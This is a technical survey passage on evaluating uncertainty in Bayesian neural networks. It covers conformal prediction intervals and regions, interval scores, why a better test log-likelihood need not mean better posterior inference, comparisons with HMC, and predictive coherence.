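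Some failures are much larger. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) reports that a bootstrap ensemble's 90% intervals contained only 65% of the targets on one materials dataset. Jordahn and colleagues found that most networks with a mean and a variance output missed their nominal coverage, and so did their own method. One version, an ensemble, covered too much at every level except 99%, and another covered too little at every level except 80%.

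### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, corrects such intervals with held-out data. The split version works with any trained model:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ points, and train the model on the training set only.
2. Compute a score for each calibration point that measures how badly the model predicted it. The simplest is the absolute residual $|y_i - \mu(x_i)|$.
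3. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. If $k$ exceeds $n$, set $\hat q$ to infinity.
4. For a new input $x$, report every value whose score is at most $\hat q$. With absolute residuals, this is the interval $\mu(x) \pm \hat q$.

Suppose a bus model's absolute errors on ten calibration journeys, in minutes and sorted, are 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 3.5, 4.1, 6.0 and 9.5. For 80% coverage, $k = \lceil 11 \times 0.8 \rceil = 9$, so $\hat q = 6.0$. If the model predicts 23 minutes for a new journey, the interval is 17 to 29 minutes. For 90% coverage, $k = 10$ and the interval is 13.5 to 32.5 minutes. For 95%, $k = 11$, but there are only ten errors, so the method returns an infinite interval.

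The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration points and the new point would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new journey's residual is then equally likely to have any of the 11 ranks, and it is at most the ninth smallest of the other ten exactly when its rank is 9 or lower. Coverage is therefore $9/11$, or 81.8%. In general, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no scores tie, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$ (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*). The argument doesn't depend on the model, so even a network that always predicts 23 minutes gets valid intervals, although wide ones.

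Exchangeability fails if roadworks begin after the calibration period, or if the residuals come from the training data, where they are too small. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage varies from one set to another, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for the ten residuals above and 0.7 points for 1,024 residuals at the 95% level.

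Using absolute residuals as the score gives every input an interval of the same width. A Bayesian network can improve on this by supplying its predicted standard deviation, which makes the score $|y-\mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$ and the interval $\mu(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x)$. If a 90% interval requires $\hat q = 2.5$ instead of the Gaussian 1.645, the network's standard deviations are about a third too small for that level. Conformalized quantile regression instead starts from a network's predicted lower and upper quantiles and moves both outward by $\hat q$, or inward if $\hat q$ is negative.

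*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) tested this kind of correction on Monte Carlo dropout with an 80% coverage target. Over 20 runs, the uncorrected dropout intervals fell short of the target, while the conformal versions reached it on most datasets. The conformalized dropout intervals still varied in width with the input. No method combined correct coverage with the narrowest intervals on every dataset.

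Conformal prediction produces an interval rather than a distribution, so it is awkward to compare with a BNN in the same table. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) computes an NLL and a CRPS for conformal prediction by fitting a Gaussian to the interval's width. This reintroduces the distributional assumption that conformal prediction avoids, and the study advises judging conformal prediction mainly by coverage and width.

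### Regions for targets with several peaks

A single interval is longer than necessary when the target's distribution has separate peaks. In the two-peak example, the shortest single interval that contains 90% of outcomes runs from $-1.13$ to $1.13$, a length of 2.26. Two intervals, each extending 0.164 on either side of a peak, contain the same share with a total length of 0.66.

The smallest region with a given probability is a highest density region, the set of all values whose density exceeds some threshold. If a region left out a stretch of high density and included a stretch of lower density with the same probability, swapping them would shorten the region.

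A conformal method can calibrate such regions in two ways. It can use the negative density $-\hat f(y \mid x)$ as the score, which gives one density threshold for all inputs. Or it can use the share of the forecast's probability that lies at a density at least as high as the outcome's:

$$s(x,y) = \mathbb{P}_{Z \sim \hat f(\cdot \mid x)}\big(\hat f(Z \mid x) \ge \hat f(y \mid x)\big).$$

Under the correct two-peak forecast, an outcome of 1.2 scores 0.954 and an outcome of 0 scores almost 1. The score is a probability integral transform (PIT) based on how the outcome's density ranks under the forecast. If the forecast is right, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 at every input, so the threshold for 90% coverage is close to 0.9.

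*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) tests the density-rank score on TabPFN and TabICL. These networks are pretrained on synthetic tables. They take a set of labelled examples and output an approximate posterior predictive distribution without further training. On nine simulated tasks, TabPFN's own 95% regions covered between 88.2% and 94.5% of outcomes when the network was given all 1,536 labelled examples. When it was given 512 and the other 1,024 were used for calibration, coverage was between 94.7% and 95.3%.

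On the three tasks with two peaks, the calibrated density regions were 15 to 57% shorter than the single intervals of two established conformal methods. One of these tasks had peaks 1.2 either side of the centre and noise with standard deviation 0.15. The ideal region for it has a total length of 1.18, and the ideal single interval has a length of 2.89. TabPFN's density regions averaged 1.28 and TabICL's 1.48, compared with 2.92 to 2.96 for the single intervals. The single intervals were already close to their optimum, so nearly all the reduction in length came from leaving out the gap between the peaks. On the tasks with one peak, density regions had no consistent advantage. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) also attributes the gain in its two-peak test mainly to the shape of the regions, since a rival method that built the same kind of region did well too.

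Probabilistic conformal prediction works with a model that only produces samples. The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearest of $L$ samples, and the region is everything within $\hat q$ of a sample. If a model samples journeys of 14, 16 and 31 minutes and calibration gives $\hat q = 1.5$, the region consists of 12.5 to 17.5 and 29.5 to 32.5 minutes. Its total length is 8 minutes, while a single interval covering both parts would be 20 minutes long. Dheur and colleagues prove that this method is the same as thresholding a density that has a round bump at each sample. The researcher does not have to choose a bandwidth, because only the ranking of possible outcomes matters and the calibration data set the radius.

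### Regions for vector targets

With several outputs, a region has to contain the whole vector, and the simplest such region is a box. A Bonferroni correction gives each of $d$ outputs an interval at level $1-\alpha/d$, so the chances of missing add up to at most $\alpha$. For 90% joint coverage of 40 outputs, each interval needs a level of 99.75%. Another option is to use the largest residual over the outputs as a single conformal score, but then every side of the box has the same length, even if one output is in minutes and another in metres.

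Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, divide each residual by a typical error for that output before taking the maximum. They take the typical errors from the same calibration data in a way that preserves exchangeability. On 29 real datasets, a staircase-shaped version of their region kept its joint coverage and had a competitive volume, and its advantage grew with the number of outputs.

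An ellipsoid uses the covariance between outputs. It contains every $y$ for which $r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r \le \hat q$, where $r$ is the vector of errors. For two Gaussian outputs with unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the 90% ellipse has an area of 6.3 and the Bonferroni box an area of 15.4. But an ellipse also covers the space between peaks. When the two-peak target has a linked second output, so that outcomes lie near $(+1,+1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, the 90% regions have these areas:

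| Region | Area |
|---|---|
| Smallest box | 5.41 |
| Ellipse with the overall covariance | 1.65 |
| Two discs, one on each peak | 0.29 |

Curved data can even make ellipses larger than boxes. *CONTRA* (2026) compares 90% regions for two simulated targets, one shaped like a moon and one like a ring. CONTRA itself trains a normalizing flow and uses the distance from the centre of the flow's Gaussian as the score. All the methods covered between 89% and 91% of outcomes, so the areas are directly comparable:

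| Region | Moon | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni box from quantiles | 2.62 | 519 |
| Local ellipse | 3.32 | 553 |
| Discs around samples | 1.66 | 197 |
| Flow (CONTRA) | 1.56 | 300 |

The flow probably lost on the ring because its region is a stretched disc, which cannot have a hole in the middle.

Dheur and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing nine methods on 13 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. They used 2,048 calibration points for each dataset and gave all the methods the same base model, a normalizing flow in the main experiments. Their results show that volumes are hard to summarise. In the table, the taxi data have two outputs, which together give the place where a New York passenger gets out, and the supply-chain data have 16.

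| Region | Taxi, median area | Supply chain, median volume | Supply chain, mean volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4.26 | 67.6 | 7.0 million |
| Density, one threshold for all inputs | 2.62 | 233 | 6,400 |
| Density-rank score | 2.62 | 42 | 5.3 billion |
| Balls around samples, fixed radius | 4.03 | 105 | 16,000 |
| Balls around samples, radius varies with input | 4.02 | 26 | 1.4 billion |

On the taxi data, density regions were nearly 40% smaller than boxes. On the supply-chain data, ranking by median volume gave almost the opposite order to ranking by mean volume. A few very uncertain inputs dominated the mean, and differences in volume multiplied across the outputs. The mean volume of the density-rank regions was about 830,000 times that of the single-threshold regions, but this is a factor of only 2.3 per output. Comparisons of volume in many dimensions should therefore report the median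 as well as the mean.

The methods that draw samples took 100 to 200 times as long as the fastest ones. Balls around samples also have to grow as outputs are added, because the samples lie further apart, so they have the same problem as kernel density estimates in many dimensions.

Diffusion models have neither a density that is easy to compute nor an invertible map. *TRACE* (Fang, Tan and Huang, 2026) scores an outcome by how badly the model removes noise added to it, because unusual outcomes are harder to restore. Its regions had the smallest volume, or one statistically close to it, on all nine dataset configurations tested. But flexible regions may not be convex, which can cause difficulties when a later decision depends on them (*Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction*, 2025).

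### An average over inputs

The conformal guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one. Suppose half of all journeys are on a steady route, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 minute, and half are on an erratic route, where it is 10 minutes. Conformal prediction with absolute residuals and a 90% target gives an interval of about ±12.8 minutes for both. This covers every journey on the steady route, where ±1.6 minutes would be enough to cover 90%. On the erratic route it covers only 80%, so the miss rate is 20%, twice the target.

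Methods that minimise the average interval width can make coverage more uneven across inputs. Intervals that contain 90% of journeys on each route have an average width of 18.1 minutes. A single density threshold for both routes covers 99% of journeys on the steady route and 81% on the erratic one. Coverage still averages 90%, and the average width falls to 15.7 minutes. Dheur and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation with an 80% target. The single threshold and the density-rank score both covered 81% of outcomes overall, but in the worst-covered band of inputs that held at least a fifth of the test data, the single threshold covered 71% and the density-rank score 80%.

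Coverage errors at different inputs can also cancel in the average. For TabICL on a noisy sine curve, Park and colleagues' procedure brought average coverage closer to 95%, from 94.2% to 95.3%, but the average absolute coverage error at individual inputs rose from 3.0 to 3.4 percentage points. The network saw fewer examples in the calibrated version, so calibration alone did not cause the rise.

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee exact coverage at every input unless it gives uselessly large regions. With continuous inputs, a finite sample may contain no points from a small part of the input space where the errors are much larger. Researchers can still check coverage within groups of similar inputs. Park and colleagues divided the test set of a dataset of academic journals into ten such groups. Calibration reduced TabPFN's average group error from 3.7 to 1.7 points,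 although the error rose in three groups.

### The interval score

Coverage is not a proper score, because a forecaster can reach the target without giving useful information. For example, she can achieve 90% coverage by reporting "between 0 and 24 hours" on nine mornings out of ten and an interval of zero length on the tenth. Reporting the average width as well would reveal the problem, but that leaves two numbers to judge by, and the two-route example shows that the narrowest intervals with the right average coverage are not the ones an honest forecaster would report.

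The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery describe, combines the two into one number, where lower is better:

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0).$$

For the 80% interval of 17 to 29 minutes, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so a journey of 31 minutes gives a score of $12 + 10 \times 2 = 32$. The score is $2/\alpha$ times the sum of two pinball losses, one for each end of the interval, at levels $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$. The expected score is therefore lowest when the interval runs between the true quantiles at those levels at every input. On the two bus routes, the honest 90% intervals have an expected score of 22.7 and the narrower ones 24.5, so the honest intervals rank first by this score but second by average width.

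This works only for the chosen level, since the score depends on just two quantiles of the distribution. A Gaussian centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.69 has the same 5% and 95% quantiles as the two-peak target. It therefore gets the best possible interval score at the 90% level, although it has one peak instead of two. Jordahn and colleagues compute the score at several levels, which takes more of the distribution into account. Averaging $\alpha/2$ times the interval score over all levels gives the CRPS, which takes all of it into account.

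## Does a better log-likelihood mean better Bayesian inference?

Researchers use the test log-likelihood to judge both forecasts and how well an algorithm approximates the posterior of a Bayesian neural network. Deshpande and colleagues list sixteen papers on approximate inference that compare algorithms this way. Such papers usually report the log-likelihood without the minus sign, so higher is better.

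A better test log-likelihood does not necessarily mean more accurate Bayesian inference. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the target at some input, $p$ the predictive distribution that follows exactly from the model's prior and observation model, and $\hat p$ the one that an approximate algorithm produces. By the KL argument, the test log-likelihood measures how close $\hat p$ is to $q$, whereas an inference algorithm is accurate if $\hat p$ is close to $p$. The two criteria agree when $p$ is close to $q$ but can conflict otherwise.

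Suppose bus journey times vary with a standard deviation of 1 minute, but the exact predictive distribution has a standard deviation of 2 because the prior allows too many kinds of network. Its expected log-likelihood is $-1.74$. A crude algorithm that misses most of the weight uncertainty and reports a standard deviation of 1.2 gets $-1.45$, which is 0.29 nats better than an algorithm that reproduces the posterior perfectly.

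### Overconfidence that goes unpunished

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, found the same conflict with real algorithms. Their data follow the curve $0.1x^3$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, and the training inputs lie between $-4$ and $-1$ or between 1 and 4, with a gap in the middle. The network has one hidden layer of 50 units, a standard normal prior on each weight, and the correct noise variance. It is small enough for HMC to serve as the reference. They ran HMC for 50,000 iterations, discarded the first 40,000 and kept every twentieth sample from the rest.

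Of the ten methods compared with this reference, probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) had the highest test log-likelihood. PBP keeps an independent Gaussian for each weight and updates it one data point at a time. Its mean prediction matched HMC's, but its uncertainty in the gap was far too small. On test inputs spread evenly from $-4$ to 4, PBP had a log-likelihood of $-0.25$, compared with $-0.42$ for HMC. Its 95% intervals averaged 2.01 wide, compared with 3.09 for HMC. The noise alone accounts for a width of 1.96, so PBP's intervals included almost no uncertainty about the weights.

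The reported numbers imply that the test targets contained no noise. PBP's typical error was 0.12, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.5, and every method's 95% intervals contained all the test targets. Noiseless targets exaggerate the advantage of narrow forecasts. PBP would probably still have beaten HMC on noisy targets because its forecast was close to the true distribution, but the margin would have been smaller.

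HMC scored worse because the prior allows many different curves across the gap, and the exact posterior keeps all of them. The true curve is nearly flat there, so the extra width lowered the log-likelihood. This is a reason to change the prior, but it doesn't show that HMC approximated the posterior badly.

Yao and colleagues then designed a task on which the exact posterior is well suited to the data. The curve is $-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$, and the training set has two points in the gap between $-2$ and 2. Some of the results for both tasks were:

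| Method | Cubic: log-likelihood | Cubic: interval width | Wavy: log-likelihood | Wavy: interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 1.79 |
| PBP | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble of 500 networks | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 1.50 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 1.67 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 2.62 |

PBP had the narrowest intervals on both tasks. This gave it the best log-likelihood on the cubic curve but the worst on the wavy one, where the function varies within the gap in the training data and a confident interpolation is badly wrong.

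Stochastic-gradient HMC, which computes each gradient on a small batch of the data, shows the reverse. Yao and colleagues judged its predictive distributions the most similar to HMC's, yet it had the lowest log-likelihood of all ten methods on the cubic curve. Even on the wavy curve the score was only a rough guide, since stochastic-gradient HMC scored slightly higher than exact HMC although its intervals were nearly 50% wider.

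### Widening a posterior on purpose

It is hard to tell what went wrong with a neural network, because nobody can write down its posterior. Deshpande and colleagues used linear regression, which has a formula for the exact posterior. In their data, $x$ is standard normal, the mean of $y$ is $x$, and the noise variance is $1+\log(1+e^x)$, which rises from 1.3 at $x=-1$ to 2.3 at $x=1$. Their model fits a slope and an intercept but fixes the noise variance at 1, so it is misspecified whatever the slope and intercept.

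They measured the error of each approximation by the 2-Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means $m_1, m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$, it is $\sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2}$. A variational approximation came within about $10^{-4}$ of the exact posterior. Scaling up its variance in steps moved it away from the exact posterior but raised the log-likelihood on 10,000 test points.

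The approximation with the highest log-likelihood also changed the scientific conclusion. The exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope was $[0.63, 1.07]$, so an analyst would conclude that $y$ increases with $x$. The widened approximation gave $[-0.29, 1.99]$, which includes zero.

The score rose because the uncertainty about the line made up for noise that the model left out. For a posterior with variance $v$ in both slope and intercept, the predictive variance is

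$$1 + v(1+x^2).$$

The width of the exact interval implies $v \approx 0.013$, so the predictive variance averages about 1.03, while the true noise variance averages 1.81. In the widened approximation, $v$ is about 0.34 and the predictive variance averages 1.68. By a rough calculation that ignores the small error in the fitted line, widening raises the expected log-likelihood from $-1.81$ to $-1.72$, compared with $-1.70$ for the true distribution.

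An analyst could get nearly all of that gain without harming the inference by setting the noise variance to 1.81 and keeping the exact posterior. This also scores about $-1.72$, and the interval for the slope becomes roughly $[0.55, 1.15]$. The original model's low score was a sign that its noise variance was wrong, so using the score to choose between approximations changes the posterior instead of correcting the noise variance.

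Ordinary tuning can cause the same failure. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curved relationship and approximated the posterior with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to snapshots from training. SWAG's learning rate determines how far the snapshots spread, and a researcher could reasonably choose it by held-out log-likelihood. Of the five values they tried, the largest gave the highest log-likelihood and the worst approximation. Its 95% interval for the slope was $[-4.46, 0.74]$, compared with $[-1.96, -1.79]$ under the exact posterior.

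### When the model is correct

Even when the model is correct, an approximate posterior can still have a higher log-likelihood than the exact one. Deshpande and colleagues drew ten points from a line with slope $-2$ and intercept $-1$ and gave the model the right noise variance. Moderately widened approximations had a higher log-likelihood than the exact posterior, and the 95% confidence intervals for the scores did not overlap. Widening the approximation further lowered the score.

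With ten data points, the posterior is somewhat off the true line, and a wider approximation can put more probability near that line. The prior also contributed a little, because it gives the slope and intercept a correlation of 0.9, and only about 2.5% of its draws are as unusual under it as the true pair. If the model is correct, the exact posterior concentrates on the true parameters as data accumulate and its predictive distribution approaches the truth, so the conflict should disappear. Deshpande and colleagues reply that essentially every real analysis is misspecified, and that someone with no uncertainty left about the parameters has little reason to use Bayesian inference.

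The log-likelihood does measure inference if one averages over problems that come from the model itself. Draw the weights from the prior, and then draw the training data $D$ and a test target $y$ from the observation model. Given $D$, the target follows the exact predictive distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid D) - \log \hat p(y \mid D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid D)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid D)\big)\Big] \ge 0.$$

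On average over such simulations, no approximation scores higher than the exact posterior, and the gap in log-likelihood equals the divergence between the two forecasts. The ten-point example doesn't contradict this, because it has one training set and one true line. A benchmark on real data also has one true process, which was not drawn from the prior. A developer who wants to test an algorithm by its log-likelihood should therefore simulate many datasets from the model, which takes little compute for small networks.

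### Measuring the distance to HMC

Researchers can also skip the outcomes and compare an algorithm's predictions directly with those of HMC. For classifiers, Izmailov and colleagues use two measures. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation compares all the class probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\big|\hat p(j \mid x_i) - p(j \mid x_i)\big|.$$

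If HMC gives a picture a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog, and another method gives 45% and 55%, the total variation between their predictions is 0.15. The methods also disagree on the most likely label. Neither total variation nor agreement takes the correct label into account.

For regression, the Wasserstein distance can do the same job using samples, without requiring a density or assuming a Gaussian. With one output and equal numbers of samples, it is the root-mean-square difference between values at matching positions after sorting both sets. If HMC samples bus journeys of 14, 16 and 31 minutes and another method samples 15, 22 and 25, the differences are 1, 6 and 6 minutes. The distance is then 4.9 minutes, although the two means are within half a minute of each other. It also depends on the shape of the distributions. If HMC's predictive distribution is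 the two-peak target with outcomes near $+1$ and $-1$, the matched Gaussian is 0.55 away from it.

Izmailov and colleagues applied their measures to a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also tested on copies of the images with noise, blur and other corruptions. SGLD and SGHMC are samplers that use small batches, and SGHMC here raises and lowers its learning rate in cycles. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

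| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

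On the ordinary test images, methods closer to HMC were also more accurate, and HMC had a better log-likelihood than every method that used less compute. On five small regression datasets, HMC did about as well as the alternatives or better, often much better. When Izmailov and colleagues made their simulation coarser and skipped its acceptance test, the log-likelihood fell from $-0.331$ to $-0.895$. *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) found that ten HMC samples gave better-calibrated predictions than 10,000 samples from a Laplace approximation under the same prior and likelihood. So a better log-likelihood is some evidence of better inference when the test data resemble the training data and the model suits them.

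On the corrupted images, closeness to HMC no longer went with higher accuracy. HMC had the lowest accuracy in the table, and the cyclical sampler, again the closest to HMC, was less accurate than plain SGLD. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) reports a similar pattern for ensembles of networks trained with random perturbations. These came closer to HMC than regular ensembles did, but were more sensitive to corruption. If the exact posterior forecasts badly on unfamiliar data, an accurate approximation of it will too.

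### The 2021 competition

*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) describes a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 that scored entries by their closeness to HMC samples. It drew hundreds of submissions, and the tasks included images, medical data and regression. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) gives the results of the three best teams:

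| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | Medical images, agreement | Regression, Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of variational Gaussians (IVON) | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.094 |
| Ensemble of SWAG Gaussians, with SGLD | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.116 |

All three winners represented several peaks of the posterior over the weights, whereas a standard variational or Laplace approximation represents one. Their ranking still depended on the task, as the runner-up was the closest to HMC on the medical images but the furthest of the three on regression.

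Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison using the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released. Modern approximations around a single peak of the posterior came closer to HMC than deep ensembles, and ensembles of those approximations came closer still. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a deep ensemble was closer to HMC than variational inference was, but that comparison used a basic variational method, so the newer algorithms may explain the difference.

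Closeness to HMC did not determine which method predicted best, even on test data similar to the training data. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that once the ensembles were large enough, plain deep ensembles generally matched or outperformed ensembles of Bayesian networks on such data.

### The cost and limits of the reference

The amount of computation HMC needs depends mainly on the length of each trajectory. Izmailov and colleagues recommend $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation, because trajectories of that length would give independent samples if the posterior were a spherical Gaussian as wide as the prior. On CIFAR-10 the prior variance was $1/5$ and the step size 0.00001, so each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass over the training data. They ran three chains of 290 samples, including the first 50 of each, which they discarded.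 This took about 61 million passes over the data.

Even that doesn't guarantee samples from the true posterior. A chain might never find a region that holds most of the probability, and no diagnostic can rule this out. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, using a ratio called $\hat R$ that is close to 1 if the chains explore the same distribution. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews, but it was very large for some individual weights.

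Different weights can define the same function, so poor mixing among the weights matters less than it might seem. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions, which is a good reason to compare predictions instead. But one HMC chain agreed with the other two on only 94.0% of test images, so a method that reaches 92.7% agreement is nearly as close to the reference as another HMC run would be. Smaller differences between methods may reflect the chains' own error.

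Others doubt that the chains cover the posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* mentions a 2023 critique by Sharma and colleagues that makes this point. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes posteriors with many high-density regions separated by stretches of low probability that are hard for samplers to cross in finite time. If the reference missed some of these regions, an algorithm that found them would look less accurate than one that also missed them. The risk is smaller for small networks, such as the 50-unit one that Yao and colleagues used, and these are also the networks on which most researchers have enough compute to run HMC.

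### Do the networks update like Bayesian models?

Exact Bayesian inference has properties that one can test for without a reference to compare against. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?* (Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, ICML 2025) tests whether common algorithms have them.

One property concerns the order of the data. Bayes' rule allows yesterday's posterior to serve as today's prior:

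$$p(w \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid w)\, p(w \mid D_1).$$

Learning from two batches in turn must therefore give the same result as learning from both at once. Another property, predictive coherence, concerns data that have not yet arrived. If a model imagines a future observation $z$ drawn from its own forecast, updates on it, and averages over all such futures, it must get back the forecast it started with:

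$$p(y \mid D) = \int p(y \mid D, z)\, p(z \mid D)\, dz.$$

Suppose a model gives a bus a 30% chance of being late tomorrow and a 30% chance of being late the day after. If the bus is late tomorrow, the model would raise the second figure to 65%, and if not, it would lower it to 15%. The average, weighted by tomorrow's probabilities, is $0.3 \times 65 + 0.7 \times 15 = 30$, which equals the current forecast, so the model is coherent. If the model would lower the figure only to 25%, the average would be 37%, and the model would be incoherent because its average updated forecast is higher than its current one.

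On synthetic regression and image classification, Pituk and colleagues found that variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and SGLD updated inconsistently, forgot earlier data when trained sequentially, and violated predictive coherence. The algorithms sometimes behaved as if they had received new data when they had not.

Some forgetting comes from approximating the posterior. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that exact Bayesian updating does not forget, under assumptions that variational and Laplace methods do not satisfy. HMC doesn't solve this in practice, because the next update needs a density for the prior and HMC gives only samples. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to HMC samples to get this density. The fit removed probability from regions of weight space that the next task needed, and the results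 were not much better than with a simple Gaussian posterior.

In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) define an incoherence ratio, which divides the squared average shift of the forecast over many imagined updates by the variance of those shifts. They measure shifts with the maximum mean discrepancy, so they need only samples to compute the ratio. The ratio is 0 for a coherent model and 1 when the systematic shift is as large as the ordinary response to data.

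Across eight real datasets, the more accurate method was often not the more coherent one. Some version of TabPFN, the network pretrained on synthetic tables, had the best log-likelihood on seven of them. On every classification dataset, TabPFN's incoherence ratio was at least about ten times that of a full Laplace approximation, which was generally less accurate. A method can also be coherent but inaccurate, since exact inference is perfectly coherent even in a badly wrong model.

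Incoherence matters most when a model chooses its own training data. One common rule picks the data point expected to reduce the uncertainty of later predictions the most. This rule can be written as several formulas that are equal under exact Bayesian updating. Reason and colleagues tested two of them on linear regression with a variational approximation that ignores correlations between weights. With the formula based on the current forecast's entropy, the model chose worse training data than random selection would have. With the one based on mutual information, the same model came within 0.008 nats of exact Bayes. In a simulated classification benchmark with eight approximate models, the two formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of choices, depending on the model. The harm from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy, not its incoherence ratio.

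### The reply from forecasters

Someone who only wants good forecasts may not care how accurate the posterior is. If PBP predicts the test data better than HMC, she can use PBP. Deshpande and colleagues largely accept this. They note that many arguments for basing decisions on the exact posterior assume a correct model, and that the log-likelihood can be a compelling measure when the aim is prediction. The doctoral thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) goes further, arguing that appeals to rationality support only exact inference and not approximate inference, "the only kind anybody does". The thesis therefore judges approximations by their expected usefulness on held-out data.

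The reply is sound, but it depends on the test data. If the test inputs had come only from the two ranges that supplied the training inputs, the log-likelihood would have revealed almost nothing about PBP's overconfidence in the gap. Even test points in the gap did not reveal it on the cubic curve, because the true function was flat there. But on the wavy curve, PBP scored $-106.78$. A forecaster who expects unfamiliar inputs needs to test on such inputs, and with several true functions, before she can trust the better score.

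She should also not use the approximation for other purposes. The widened line forecasts $y$ better than the exact posterior of the same model, but it is useless for deciding whether $y$ depends on $x$. If an approximation has a better log-likelihood than an accurate HMC run, she should first try a better prior or observation model. Setting the noise variance to 1.81, for example, gave the same gain in log-likelihood and kept the slope's interval narrow.

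## Which scores detect errors in high-dimensional or multimodal predictions?

A proper score guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected value. The score, the error and the number of dimensions determine whether a test set of ordinary size is enough to detect a particular wrong forecast.

The number of outputs matters a great deal to the score, but the number of inputs hardly does. A network may use 3 features or 3,000 to forecast a bus journey, but the forecast is still a distribution over one number. Scoring several test points together also increases the number of outputs, since ten journeys scored jointly form a target with ten components.

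### Several test points at once

The usual NLL scores each test point separately, so it cannot measure how well a model predicts which of its errors will occur together. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins. Each coin has an unknown chance of heads, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A model that gives every toss an independent 50% chance of heads has the best possible score on single tosses. But two tosses of the same coin both land heads with probability 1/3, because a head is evidence that the coin favours heads. The independent forecast gives 1/4 because it ignores this evidence, so a gambler who relied on it would never learn which coins to pick.

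On ten tosses of one coin, the correct joint forecast has an expected NLL 1.08 nats lower than the independent forecast. If each toss instead uses a coin drawn at random from a bag of 1,000, the chance that any coin repeats is only about 4%, and the advantage falls to about 0.003 nats. The number of inputs matters for joint scoring for the same reason: random points in a high-dimensional space are rarely similar enough for one outcome to be informative about another. In a logistic regression with five or more inputs, even 10,000 test points scored jointly did not clearly separate the optimal forecaster from one that gave every label a 50% chance.

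Osband and colleagues' remedy is dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs at random and then draws ten test points from them, with repeats. This separated the forecasters at any input dimension. They also used it to compare seven methods on ten classification datasets with input dimensions from 4 to 3,072. After tuning, the methods did not differ significantly on single points but differed greatly on the joint score.

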